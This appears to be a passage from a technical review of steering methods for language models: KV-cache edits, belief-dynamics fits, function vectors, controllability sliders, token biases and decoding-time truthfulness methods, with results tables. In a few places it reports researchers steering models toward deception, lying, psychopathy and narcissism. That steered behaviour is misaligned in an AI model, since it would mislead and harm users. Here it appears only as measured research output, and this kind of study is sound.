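When a transformer processes a token, each attention layer stores two vectors for it, a key and a value. For every later token, the layer uses the keys to weight the earlier tokens, then takes the weighted average of their values. Activation steering at a middle layer changes the input to all the layers above it, and therefore the keys and values they store. These altered keys and values can affect later tokens even after the steering has stopped.

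Changing the logits doesn't alter any stored entries, so if the system picks the same token it would have picked without steering, everything that follows is also the same. This is also true of a vector added after the last layer, since no attention layer remains to store its effect.

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, showed that editing the stored entries is enough to steer a model. They let the model read the prompt, changed the keys and values of one token at every layer, and then let it write without further intervention. They derived the changes by comparing prompts whose examples included worked reasoning with prompts whose examples gave only answers. Their method raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2's score on a set of science questions from 74.3% to 79.3%, while ordinary activation steering left it at 74.2%. On school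 mathematics, their method lowered the model's score from 68.5% to 67.2%.

This makes activation steering resemble prompting, which also works through stored entries. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) derived conditions under which changing an existing token has exactly the same effect on an attention head as adding a token to the prompt. Suppose that, before the weights are scaled to sum to one, the existing token has a weight of 3 and a value of 10, and the added token would have a weight of 1 and a value of 2. Giving the existing token a weight of 4 and a value of 8 produces the same output, because $3 \times 10 + 1 \times 2 = 4 \times 8$. Such a change is possible if the token's activation can be changed in some way that affects its weight but not its value.

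The main derivation covers a single head and holds the earlier tokens' activations fixed. Under these conditions, one change gives an exact match for a family of later activations. For other activations, the possible error grows with their distance from that family. In tests on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the match became less accurate as the number of added or steered tokens grew.

Zhu and Zhu then steered only the last token of the prompt, or a short run of tokens starting there. In one example, this made the model respond to a question about synthesising a drug by writing "Sorry" and then refusing. The opening word could explain the rest of the reply, since a model that has written "Sorry" is likely to go on refusing. Output steering could have had the same effect by promoting that one token. Early steering also influenced how models formatted a final answer after long reasoning, which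 is harder to attribute to the opening word. Still, the steered model may have reasoned in different words, and Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the effect came from the stored entries or the generated text.

### When a steered answer corrects itself

One way to separate the two is to give steered text to an unsteered model. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues did this with answers that had gone off topic in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while steering its activations at every token toward a feature for body positions. The model began writing about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, though with a stray reference to a law of optics.

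Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses, and four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials.

McKenzie and colleagues copied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers into new replies and let the unsteered model continue. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, while the steered model did so in 2% to 3% in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% of the steered model's.

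The off-topic text was therefore enough to prompt a correction, and activation steering made corrections rarer and less successful. A model under output steering is in much the same position as this unsteered model, because it processes the odd text with its ordinary activations. If a logit change makes the model write that Sydney is the capital, its own prediction may then favour a correction, and the system has to change the logits again to suppress it. This is an inference, since the experiment did not include output steering. The experiment also removed the altered stored entries and the continuing steering together, so it doesn't show which of them hindered corrections.

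A second experiment kept the steering on and scored the continuations for relevance. The score was 8.7 with no text to continue from, 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the recovery. The rest may come from the wording of the correction, which explicitly rejects the earlier topic, or from something in the model's internal state.

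### Steering as a change in belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe prompting and steering with one equation. They treat a model as having a degree of belief in a concept, such as a personality it should adopt. Examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, while a steering vector changes how likely the concept was to begin with. If $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the concept and $N$ is the number of examples, then

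$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\lambda + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The left side is the log-odds. The constant $b$ is their starting value, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how evidence accumulates more slowly as examples are added.

Suppose $b = -4$, $a = 2$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. With 16 examples and no steering, the log-odds are −2 and the probability is 12%. Steering at $\lambda = 1$ raises the probability to 50%, and $\lambda = 2$ raises it to 88%. Without steering, the model would need 64 examples to reach 50%. Under this equation, a small change in steering strength or the number of examples can have a large effect when the probability is near 50%, but has little effect elsewhere.

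Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with five personalities, including psychopathy and narcissism, and up to 128 examples. They fitted the four constants at some steering strengths and predicted the model's average behaviour at others. The predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98.

For a vector added to the final activation, the log-odds between any two tokens are necessarily linear in $\lambda$. Here the linear relationship is an empirical finding about steering at a middle layer, and it applies to a concept rather than a particular token. The answer that fits the personality is "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the other half, so a fixed bias toward "Yes" would help with one half and hurt with the other. An effect that favours the fitting answer in both halves must depend on the question, which the Jacobian allows.

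The fit holds only within a middle range of strengths, roughly −3 to 3 for some personalities and −1.5 to 1.5 for others. It describes averages, so it is compatible with Braun's finding that steering shifts the answers to some questions in the wrong direction. Steering also had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. "Belief" is an interpretation of the answers, since any mechanism that added a constant to the log-odds would fit equally well, even if it didn't resemble the effect of new information.

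### Does a steered model compute as if its input had changed?

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) examines whether editing a model's internal state changes the information it computes from or only pushes it toward a particular word. For example, a model might be tracking a light switch and have just written "on". An experimenter changes its internal record to "off" but leaves the written word alone. A model that uses the edited record should then write "on" if told to flip the switch and "off" if told to leave it alone. An edit that only pushed the model toward the word "off" would favour "off" in both cases.

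The real task had eight possible states. Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write down the state after every move, then edited its internal record of one part of the state. The next state the model wrote matched the edited record in 80% and 91% of cases in two versions of the task, compared with about 2% for comparable random edits. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly, so the model was computing from the edited record.

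They then tested function vectors, a kind of steering vector built from the average outputs of selected attention heads. The Qwen vector was for turning verbs into the past tense, and a Llama vector was for translating English into Spanish. The examples in each prompt had shuffled answers, which hid the task, and the vector was supposed to restore it. For comparison, the experimenters copied in activations from a prompt with correct examples. The table gives each intervention's effect as a share of the effect of copying those activations at the chosen layer and all later ones.

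| Change at the chosen layer only | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the steering vector, scaled to the natural difference between prompts | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the steering vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |

The vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. They did not put the model in the state that correct examples would have produced at that layer. A linear approximation based on small changes may also be inaccurate for vectors this large.

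In Llama, other vectors of the same size had little effect or a negative one. In Qwen, three vectors built for other purposes or in other ways worked at least as well as the intended one, with effects of 61% to 67%. Shih and colleagues also changed which labels stood for which answers while keeping the task the same. The unsteered models used the new labels correctly, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old ones. That part resembles a fixed token bias more than a change in the model's understanding of the task.

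These results come from one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. They don't rule out a changed state that is spread over several layers or that forms later in the computation. They also don't contradict the belief equation, because two different mechanisms can change the answers in the same way.

### One vector for memory and text

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, published in October, used a single vector to control whether a model answers from memory or from a supplied text. They found it as follows:

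1. Ask each question alone and again after a passage that gives a false answer. An example is "What is the capital of France?", with and without a sentence naming Lyon.
2. Keep the questions that the model answers correctly alone, including in four rewordings, but answers with the false alternative after the passage.
3. Average the activations at the last token of each kind of prompt, and choose the layer where the two averages point in the most different directions, leaving out the final layer.
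4. Subtract the average with the passage from the average without it.

They steer the model by adding $\lambda$ times this vector at the chosen layer, only at the last token of the prompt. A positive $\lambda$ steers the model toward its memory, and a negative one toward the text. Unlike context-aware decoding, this method needs no second run of the model, because the vector is an average over other questions.

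Llama 3.1 was given a passage with a false date and asked when the first Ninja Turtles came out. Without steering, it answered "1999". With a moderate push toward memory, it wrote that the first comic appeared in "1984, not 1999", and with a stronger push it wrote only "1984". The scoring counts an answer as coming from memory only if it contains the remembered answer and not the passage's, so the second reply gets no credit although it is correct.

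Much of the vector's effect doesn't depend on a conflict between the passage and the model's memory. Lou and colleagues also built vectors from passages that agreed with the model's memory or were unrelated to the question. These pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90. On one set of contradictory passages, the original vector raised the share of answers from memory from 15.9% to 86.5%, and the vector from agreeing passages raised it to 72.6%. The direction may mostly separate prompts that contain a passage from prompts that don't.

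Steering also lowered accuracy when there was no conflict to resolve. On questions that models had answered perfectly without a passage, steering toward memory reduced accuracy to 81–98%, depending on the question set, and steering toward the text reduced it to 86–92%.

The table compares output steering with activation steering on NQ-Swap. CK-PLUG and CSKS change the output probabilities, and the other methods change activations. Each pair of figures gives the percentage of memory answers when steering toward memory, then the percentage of text answers when steering toward the text. SpARE steers features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. JuICE, the method from *Taming Knowledge Conflicts*, runs the model twice and adds scaled copies of selected attention heads' outputs from the first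 run to the second. ContextFocus is a steering vector designed to make answers follow the text.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 33.7 / 49.4 | 46.5 / 36.7 | 32.8 / 52.6 | 42.2 / 45.8 |
| Knowledge-selection vector | 56.8 / 55.5 | 54.6 / 56.0 | 80.9 / 65.4 | 59.0 / 60.2 |
| SpARE | 58.7 / 52.7 | 49.2 / 54.4 | 77.3 / 68.3 | 55.4 / 55.9 |
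| JuICE | 53.4 / 54.5 | 53.3 / 48.4 | 78.4 / 66.9 | 57.1 / 58.3 |
| ContextFocus | 44.6 / 56.8 | 49.1 / 42.3 | 45.2 / 58.1 | 47.7 / 51.2 |
| CK-PLUG | 54.5 / 53.4 | 52.9 / 55.2 | 74.7 / 64.3 | 56.2 / 57.7 |
| CSKS | 52.4 / 57.2 | 51.7 / 49.7 | 66.3 / 62.9 | 54.3 / 56.8 |

On Llama, SpARE produced the most memory answers and CSKS the most text answers. In the original table, the vector's 55.5% for text answers is in bold as the best result, although CSKS and ContextFocus both scored higher. The vector beat CK-PLUG in every comparison, including those on a second set of questions, but often by only one to three points.

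Lou and colleagues ran all the methods themselves and tuned their vector's strength on other questions from NQ-Swap. The developers of the rival methods might have chosen better settings for them, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The results are better evidence that adding the vector at a single token can shift the choice of source about as much as adjusting the probabilities of every token.

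Where the steering vector is added within a layer can matter more than whether a method steers activations or outputs. When Lou and colleagues steered Mistral halfway through the chosen layer instead of at its end, the share of text answers rose from 60.2% to 71.1%. This 10.9-point gain is larger than the vector's lead over CK-PLUG on any of the four models.

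## How much control there is and what it costs in fluency

The strength λ works like a dial, and an average score shows only part of how well the dial works. Suppose an editor uses it to make emails more formal. Let $y_q(\lambda)$ be the formality of the email that the model writes for request $q$. Full control over formality requires five things:

- Direction: a positive λ raises $y_q$.
- Range: every level of formality the editor wants has a setting of λ that reaches it.
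- Smoothness: a small change in λ never makes $y_q$ jump.
- Reversal: a negative λ lowers $y_q$.
- Selectivity: fluency, relevance and accuracy stay as they were.

Steering moves the answers to some questions in the wrong direction. Braun tried to predict these anti-steerable questions, and *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) counted them for Contrastive Activation Addition. Every style of training prompt tested had a positive average effect, but 29% to 43% of answers moved the wrong way. For the six behaviours hardest to steer, about half did.

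An average over many emails can also hide abrupt changes in individual ones. With greedy decoding, an email changes only when a different token becomes the most probable at some position. If ten emails switch from informal to formal at ten different steering strengths, their average formality rises steadily even though no single email changes gradually.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, built a writing tool with such a dial. A user can turn a word in the prompt, such as "funny", into a slider. The tool then runs an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with and without that word:

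$$\log p_{\text{new}} = \log p_{\text{without}} + \lambda\,[\log p_{\text{with}} - \log p_{\text{without}}] - \log Z$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the word has no effect, at $\lambda = 1$ the result is the same as ordinary prompting, and higher values exaggerate the effect. Another language model rated the outputs from 1 to 7. On a perfectly calibrated seven-point slider, each step would raise the rating by one point. The tool raised it by 0.61 points per step, compared with 0.32 for writing the level into the prompt as a number. The slider ends at 3 because the effect stopped growing at a $\lambda$ of about 3.3. It starts at 0 because negative values were hard to interpret. For example, subtracting "funny" might make a text either solemn or dull.

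Steering is easier to reverse for qualities with a natural opposite. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that positive strengths moved models toward the high end of a personality trait and negative strengths moved them toward the low end. Control can still fall short of the extremes. CK-PLUG, for example, never brought Llama 3's memory share above 72%.

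### RealControlBench

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) measures direction and selectivity together. It compares prompting with six kinds of activation steering on three models, but does not test output steering.

In one part of the study by Cai and colleagues, the model must answer in lowercase, in one sentence, without commas, with a question at the end, or with the exact closing sentence "Hope this helps!". They built the steering vectors from 100 questions, each with and without the instruction, and then steered the models on 200 other questions without the instruction. An answer counts as a success only if it obeys the constraint, is coherent and adequately answers the question.

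The table gives scores in per cent without steering, with prompting, and with the best activation-steering method for that model and test.

| Test | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obeying a constraint | 3.2 / 95.6 / 39.3 | 0.5 / 90.9 / 28.0 | 0.5 / 89.9 / 34.0 |
| Right first decision about a software tool, then a correct call | 13.0 / 24.5 / 18.3 | 2.0 / 20.8 / 4.0 | 20.5 / 45.3 / 26.5 |
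| Tool use in longer conversations | 8.3 / 9.5 / 10.5 | 3.0 / 4.7 / 7.0 | 0.5 / 1.0 / 1.2 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 81.4 / 79.3 / 84.3 | 48.6 / 52.1 / 51.8 | 50.4 / 47.9 / 51.1 |
| Judging whether a command is safe | 37.2 / 46.9 / 48.3 | 34.7 / 51.1 / 46.1 | 33.8 / 48.9 / 51.1 |

Prompting easily beat activation steering on constraints, and no form of steering ever produced the fixed closing sentence. For each constraint, Cai and colleagues picked the layer and strength that scored highest on the test questions themselves, which favours steering, so the gap is probably larger than the table shows. On the other tests, steering sometimes scored slightly higher, but no single method was consistently best.

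Inference-Time Intervention had almost no effect on whether answers met the constraints. The method selects attention heads by how accurately a classifier can tell from their outputs whether the prompt contains the instruction. In Qwen3, for each constraint, at least 643 of the 1,152 heads gave perfect accuracy, so accuracy did not distinguish the heads that would change the answer.

Steering often changed the target behavior in the intended direction but affected other behavior too. On Llama, steering with a probe's weights shortened written reasoning by 23%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. A prompt asking for brevity shortened it by 30% and left accuracy at 47.2%. The benchmark reports only one chosen strength per target, so it does not test whether the effect changes smoothly with strength or reverses when the steering direction is reversed.

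### Why equal steps have unequal effects

Even an ideal method changes probabilities unevenly, so the same steering strength λ can greatly change one answer and hardly affect another. Suppose that log-odds rise linearly with λ, as in Bigelow and colleagues' equation, here by 1 per unit. A token that starts at 10% reaches 23%, 45%, 69% and 86% as λ rises from 1 to 4, with successive gains of 13, 22, 24 and 17 points. A token that starts at 1% reaches only 3%, 7%, 17% and 36%.

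*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) extends this to a whole vocabulary. It analyses a simplified model in which each token belongs to one concept, each text contains tokens from only one concept, and the predictions match the training data exactly. The steering vector is a difference of averages. Let $M(v)$ be the average log-probability of token $v$ after texts that express the wanted concept, minus its average after texts that don't. Steering adds $\lambda M(v)$ to the token's logit, which is the same kind of fixed bias as adding a vector to the final activation produces.

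A token's probability rises only while its $M$ is above the average $M$ under the steered distribution. That average grows with λ, so most tokens gain at first, reach a peak and then decline. In this invented example, steering toward joy favours two words over a neutral one:

| Token | M | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| joyful | 2 | 5% | 23% | 59% | 84% |
| pleasant | 1 | 15% | 26% | 24% | 13% |
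| ordinary | 0 | 80% | 51% | 17% | 3% |

The probability of "pleasant" peaks at 27% when λ is about 1.4, then falls as "joyful" becomes more likely. Their combined probability keeps rising along an S-shaped curve, but the vocabulary narrows.

The theory also predicts that, for small steering strengths λ, cross-entropy on ordinary text rises by about $\tfrac12 V\lambda^2$, where $V$ is the average variance of $M$, so doubling a small λ roughly quadruples the increase. The increase has no term proportional to λ because the unsteered model already predicts its training text as well as possible. This result concerns the prediction of ordinary text, so it doesn't rule out gains on a particular task.

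Real transformers rescale their activations, so when λ is extremely large, the output depends only on the direction of the steering vector and no longer on the prompt, and cross-entropy levels off.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven language models. Cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero strength and flattened at large strengths in all eleven, and individual tokens showed the predicted peaks. The probability of the concept appearing in the output mostly followed an S-curve, with exceptions where punctuation became the most likely token. They suggest first finding the largest strength that does not make the output collapse, then choosing the best strength below it that keeps quality acceptable. But the peaks shift with the prompt, so no single λ is best for every question.

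### How fluency breaks

Steering toward a concept also raises the probability of tokens that fit the concept but not the sentence. If the steering is constant, it keeps favouring the same words after the model has used them, which encourages repetition. Subtracting one set of token scores from another can also cause loops, which is why DoLa needs a repetition penalty.

Steering also worsens the build-up of errors over a long answer. With the 3% chance of a bad token from Aboulalaâ's example, only about 5% of 100-token answers have no bad tokens ($0.97^{100}$). With a 0.1% chance, about 90% have none. Going from 0.1% to 3% raises the log-odds of a bad token by only 3.4, so quality can collapse over a fairly narrow range of λ. This calculation treats errors at different steps as independent, which they are not in practice.

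Researchers often measure fluency by perplexity, but a single absurd token barely affects it. If 100 tokens each have a probability of 50%, perplexity is 2. Replacing one with a one-in-a-million token raises it only to 2.3. Repetitive text can have very low perplexity because it is easy to predict, while a legitimate change of style can raise it. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a fluent passage answers the question.

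Using perplexity as a filter can make control look better than it is. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* reports that traits changed steadily with λ, but it left out every setting that raised perplexity by more than 50%. If a trait weakens once the text becomes incoherent, this filter could remove the evidence.

### SWAI and the best token bias

SWAI, the token-bias method from *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, shows such a decline. Its score for each token is a difference in log-odds:

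$$s(v) = \log(\text{odds of } v \text{ in wanted texts}) - \log(\text{odds of } v \text{ in other texts})$$

A word that makes up 0.2% of elementary texts and 0.05% of the others scores about 1.4. SWAI smooths the counts and divides each score by its standard error, so that a few chance occurrences don't give a rare word a high score. At each step, SWAI applies the bias to the 50 highest-scoring tokens among the model's 100 most likely.

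If the favoured tokens hold 30% of the probability among these candidates, biases of 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 raise their share to 54%, 66%, 76% and 84%. In the reading-level test, accuracy was 64.7% at a bias of 1, peaked at 84.5% at 1.5, and fell at 2 and 2.5. It probably fell because a strong bias selects words that suit the reading level but not the sentence, so the text stops reading like a good example of that level.

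SWAI reached 77.2% on politeness, compared with 56.7% for prompting and 68.8% for DExperts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 used in both tests was a base model, so prompting was a weak baseline. Prompting was much stronger on RealControlBench, which used instruction-tuned models.

The gains depend on the scores in the table, since shuffling them among the tokens lowered accuracy by 25 to 46 points. When the target was elementary text, using the table for advanced text cut accuracy from 91.7% to 9.5%, so changing tables can reverse the control. SWAI also increased the share of words typical of the target class without increasing the shares of words typical of other classes, although this measures selectivity only for vocabulary.

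SWAI was more accurate than prompting on both reading level and politeness. Its perplexity was lower than prompting's for reading level (8.9 versus 12.0) but higher for politeness (25.9 versus 18.6).

### Why style is easier to steer than facts

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested steering for 50 behaviours on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They built each steering vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly the answers showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. The table compares four of their five behaviour categories.

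| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Coherence averaged 49 with steering, compared with about 88 with prompting. Relevance averaged 44 with steering, compared with 79 and 82 for the two prompted models. These averages cover all trials, at steering strengths from 1 to 20, so they may include many settings well beyond the best one. As steering strength increased, the behaviour grew stronger up to moderate strengths and then weakened, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

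Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. They argue that a steering vector can change how a model tends to speak but cannot supply the biographical facts needed to answer as Marie Curie.

A more specific explanation is the number of acceptable words. Many different words make a sentence cheerful, and they can appear almost anywhere, so a general push has many chances to work. A factual question usually has one right answer, and the next question needs a different one. For example, a question about Marie Curie should produce "radium" if it asks about a discovery and "Warsaw" if it asks about her birthplace. A fixed vector's effect can vary with the question, but the vector itself doesn't specify which fact to choose.

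Steering can change a model's factual answers. Billa used a vector for Paris to make Gemma place Big Ben there, but this worked because the experimenter had already chosen the answer. At extreme strengths, Taimeskhanov and colleagues' vector for lying promoted words such as "thieves" and "truth", which relate to lying but are not lies.

Steering also has trouble with exact wording, even when no knowledge is involved. It never produced "Hope this helps!", which requires particular tokens in a particular place. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* that control often gets worse as targets move from what to express, to how to express it, to the specific form it should take. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' writing tool, sliders control tone, but choices such as the number of paragraphs go directly into the prompt.

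Bas and Novak steered only one layer of one model in their comparison, and other layers might work better for public figures. Steering reliably produced double spacing but often failed to produce capital letters, so some styles are harder to steer than others.

### Acting only at uncertain tokens

Most tokens in an answer don't need steering. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 99.9% at each of 1,000 steps. With sampling, it gets all of them right 37% of the time. Steering that lowers the right token's log-odds by 1 at every step reduces this to 7%, although each probability falls only to 99.7%.

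In *Less is More*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) steer only when the entropy of the next-token distribution exceeds a threshold. At those steps, they run the model again with the phrase "OUTPUT ERROR" added to the text and subtract that prediction at $\lambda = 0.5$. Contrasting two prompts this way is called classifier-free guidance.

They tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and averaged eight runs:

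| Where the method acts | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 73.8% |
| Every token | 73.3% |
| Only confident tokens (entropy up to 1.5) | 71.7% |
| Only uncertain tokens (entropy above 1.5) | 78.3% |

The successful version changed the distribution at only 1.9% of tokens. Its gain was between one and two problems per run, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. The contrast was larger in the 32-billion-parameter model, where steering every token lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 72.9%, while steering only uncertain tokens raised it to between 82.5% and 84.6% at four of the five thresholds.

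Other results raise doubts about why the method works. With steering, DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions rose from 29.3% to 51.5%, but ordinary greedy decoding gave highly repetitive answers, so steering may have helped mainly by reducing this repetition. Yang and colleagues also found that adding "apple" or even "OUTPUT CORRECT" in place of "OUTPUT ERROR" improved on ordinary decoding, although by less, so steering away from errors cannot be the whole explanation.

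Tang and colleagues provide separate evidence with a method that subtracts a prediction based on partly masked reasoning. Across four mathematics competitions, the same Qwen3 model averaged 64.0% with ordinary decoding, 67.4% with Yang and colleagues' method and 67.7% with Tang and colleagues' method. The latter also shortened answers on the two AIME tests and left lengths about the same on the other two. *SPREG* (2026) likewise uses entropy to detect failing reasoning as the model generates an answer, and criticises earlier methods for keeping guidance strength constant throughout.

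A threshold protects confident mistakes as well as confident correct answers. In the example about Australia's capital, the distribution has an entropy of about 0.7 with natural logarithms. A threshold of 0.5 would allow a correction, but a threshold of 1.5 would leave "Sydney" in place.

### Running costs

Running a model more than once per token adds the most time. The table compares measured times with those of ordinary decoding. The measurements come from different models and hardware, so small differences mean little.

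| Method | Extra work | Time relative to ordinary decoding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed steering vector | One vector addition at each steered layer | Little change |
| Memory Decoder | One small model | 1.28 times |
| SLED | Predictions from all earlier layers | At least 1.29 times (7B) and 1.67 times (70B) |
| Proxy-tuning | Two small models | 2.4 times (13B) and 1.5 times (70B) |
| Guidance at every token | A second prediction every time | 2.4 to 2.7 times |
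| Guidance at uncertain tokens | A second prediction when needed | 0.87 to 1.34 times |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | Two more runs of the model | About 3 times |

The two rows for guidance come from Yang and colleagues, who measured the total time for five sets of questions. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, ordinary decoding took 4,547 seconds and guidance at every token took 12,411. Guidance at uncertain tokens took between 3,954 and 6,081 seconds, depending on the threshold. The fastest setting took less time than ordinary decoding only because its answers were shorter.

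The methods also differ in memory use. Ordinary guidance stores a second set of keys and values for the whole text. Yang and colleagues avoid this by adding their two-word phrase to the keys and values the model has already stored. Tang and colleagues replace words throughout the earlier reasoning, so they must store a full second set even though they use it for only some tokens.

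## Whether the answers become more truthful

Suppose a judge marks 70 of a model's 100 answers as true before steering and 80 after. Steering may have corrected ten false answers, which is usually the goal. It may instead have replaced ten false answers with "I have no comment", which counts as truthful. A change of style might have the same effect, for instance if more answers open with "There is no evidence that", which suits a test of popular misconceptions. A more lenient judge could also mark 80 of the original answers as true. Scoring informativeness reveals the non-answers, but detecting the effects of style or a lenient judge takes further controls.

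### A controlled test of 15 methods

DoLa and Inference-Time Intervention became known for gains on base models and lightly tuned ones, which gave few true and informative answers to begin with. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tests whether such gains persist on newer models and under stricter conditions. The study covers 15 methods, five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and three sets of questions, but it does not test every combination. Most of the TruthfulQA results come from the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama 3. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 judged the answers, and the table gives the percentage it marked as both true and informative.

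| Method | Questions | Greedy | With the method | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling at temperature 0.3 | 817 | 61.1 | 62.1 | +1.0 |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 200 | 61.0 | 60.0 | −1.0 |
| Inference-Time Intervention, best of four settings | 100 | 58.0 | 56.0 | −2.0 |
| Contrastive decoding, λ = 0.5 | 100 | 59.0 | 57.0 | −2.0 |
| TRACE-LD, a learned logit adapter | 817 | 61.1 | 59.1 | −2.0 |
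| LoRA fine-tuning | 100 | 59.0 | 49.0 | −10.0 |
| Reasoning before answering | 200 | 61.0 | 73.0 | +12.0 |
| Self-critique and revision | 817 | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3.1 |

On 100 questions, a loss of two points is a net loss of two answers. Temperature 0.3 gained two points on the first 100 questions but only one on the full set. Sun estimates that even with all 817 questions, the test could reliably detect only changes of about 4.8 points or more. The results are therefore evidence against gains as large as the original ones, but they can't distinguish a small gain from a small loss.

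The seven DoLa settings differed in which early layers the method could subtract. They scored between 58% and 60%, against 61% for greedy decoding, a difference of two to six answers out of 200. The seven lower scores are not independent evidence of a systematic effect, because all the settings were tested on the same questions with the same model. Nguyen and colleagues, who used DoLa as a baseline for their own method, found that it scored 0 to 1 point higher than greedy decoding on TruthfulQA in four other instruction-tuned models. Together, the two studies suggest that DoLa makes little difference to instruction-tuned models.

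Contrastive decoding shows how much depends on the way of combining truth and informativeness. At $\lambda = 0.5$, true answers rose from 66% to 93%, while informative ones fell from 69% to 61%. From these figures and the combined scores, we can work out what changed in the 100 answers:

| Answers | Greedy | Contrastive decoding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True and informative | 59 | 57 |
| True but uninformative | 7 | 36 |
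| False | 34 | 7 |

False answers were mostly replaced by uninformative ones. If Sun had multiplied the rates of truthful and informative answers, as Li and colleagues do, the same answers would have raised the score from 45.5% to 56.7%.

Sun also raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 2, mostly with 50 questions per setting. Informativeness fell from 76% to 42% and the combined score from 66% to 40%. Truthfulness stayed between 84% and 93% without a trend. This is odd if subtraction caused the jump in truthfulness from 66%, because a $\lambda$ of 0.1 should leave most answers close to the greedy ones. Part of the jump may come from the choice of questions or from differences in scoring.

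### Training on the test questions

TRACE-LD is a small network that reads the model's activations and highest logits, then adds a correction of at most 2 to each logit. Sun trained it on 512 examples from HaluEval. On TruthfulQA, a different set of questions about facts, it improved 72 answers and worsened 88. In a sample of 2,946 tokens, it changed 15.3% of the model's choices, and more than half of the changes were to function words such as "the" and "of". The changes were spread evenly over the answers, so TRACE-LD doesn't seem to have learned where the factual claims are.

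On the first 200 questions, the adapter scored half a point higher than greedy decoding. But greedy decoding answered "I have no comment" to 7.5% of them, and the adapter did so for only 1%. On the questions that greedy decoding did not refuse, the adapter scored 2.7 points lower.

A version trained on data that overlapped with 27% of the test questions appeared to gain 7.5 points. A learned method can memorise answers it has seen, and this comparison suggests that it did. A second experiment points the other way, however. Sun trained a simpler adapter with different amounts of overlap and tested each version on 200 questions:

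| Training data | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None (greedy decoding) | 61.0% |
| HaluEval, no overlap | 62.5% |
| TruthfulQA, 5% of test questions | 61.0% |
| TruthfulQA, 15% of test questions | 60.5% |
| TruthfulQA, 27% of test questions | 59.5% |

In this study, scores were lower where overlap was higher, but the highest and lowest scores differed by only six answers. Sun's extended version of the study therefore says that these figures do not isolate an effect of contamination. Overlap is still a good reason to distrust a reported gain, but the study doesn't establish how much overlap adds to the gain.

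### The same answers under different judges

Sun had other models rescore the 817 greedy answers, the adapter's answers and the self-critique revisions. The table gives the greedy score as a percentage and each method's change from it in percentage points.

| Judge | Greedy | Adapter | Self-critique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original marks | 61 | −2.0 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, second run | 63 | +1.0 | not tested |
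| Qwen-235B | 51 | −1.5 | +2.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39 | −2.3 | −3.9 |

The greedy score was 22 points lower under GPT-6 Astra than under the original judge for the same answers. Rewording the judge's instructions also moved the score for one set of 100 answers between 76% and 83%. TruthfulQA scores from papers that used different judges are therefore hard to compare. Comparing two methods under the same judge is safer, but even the direction of a change can depend on the judge. For self-critique, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from +0.5 to +5.6 points under the original judge and from −6.5 to −1.5 under GPT-6 Astra.

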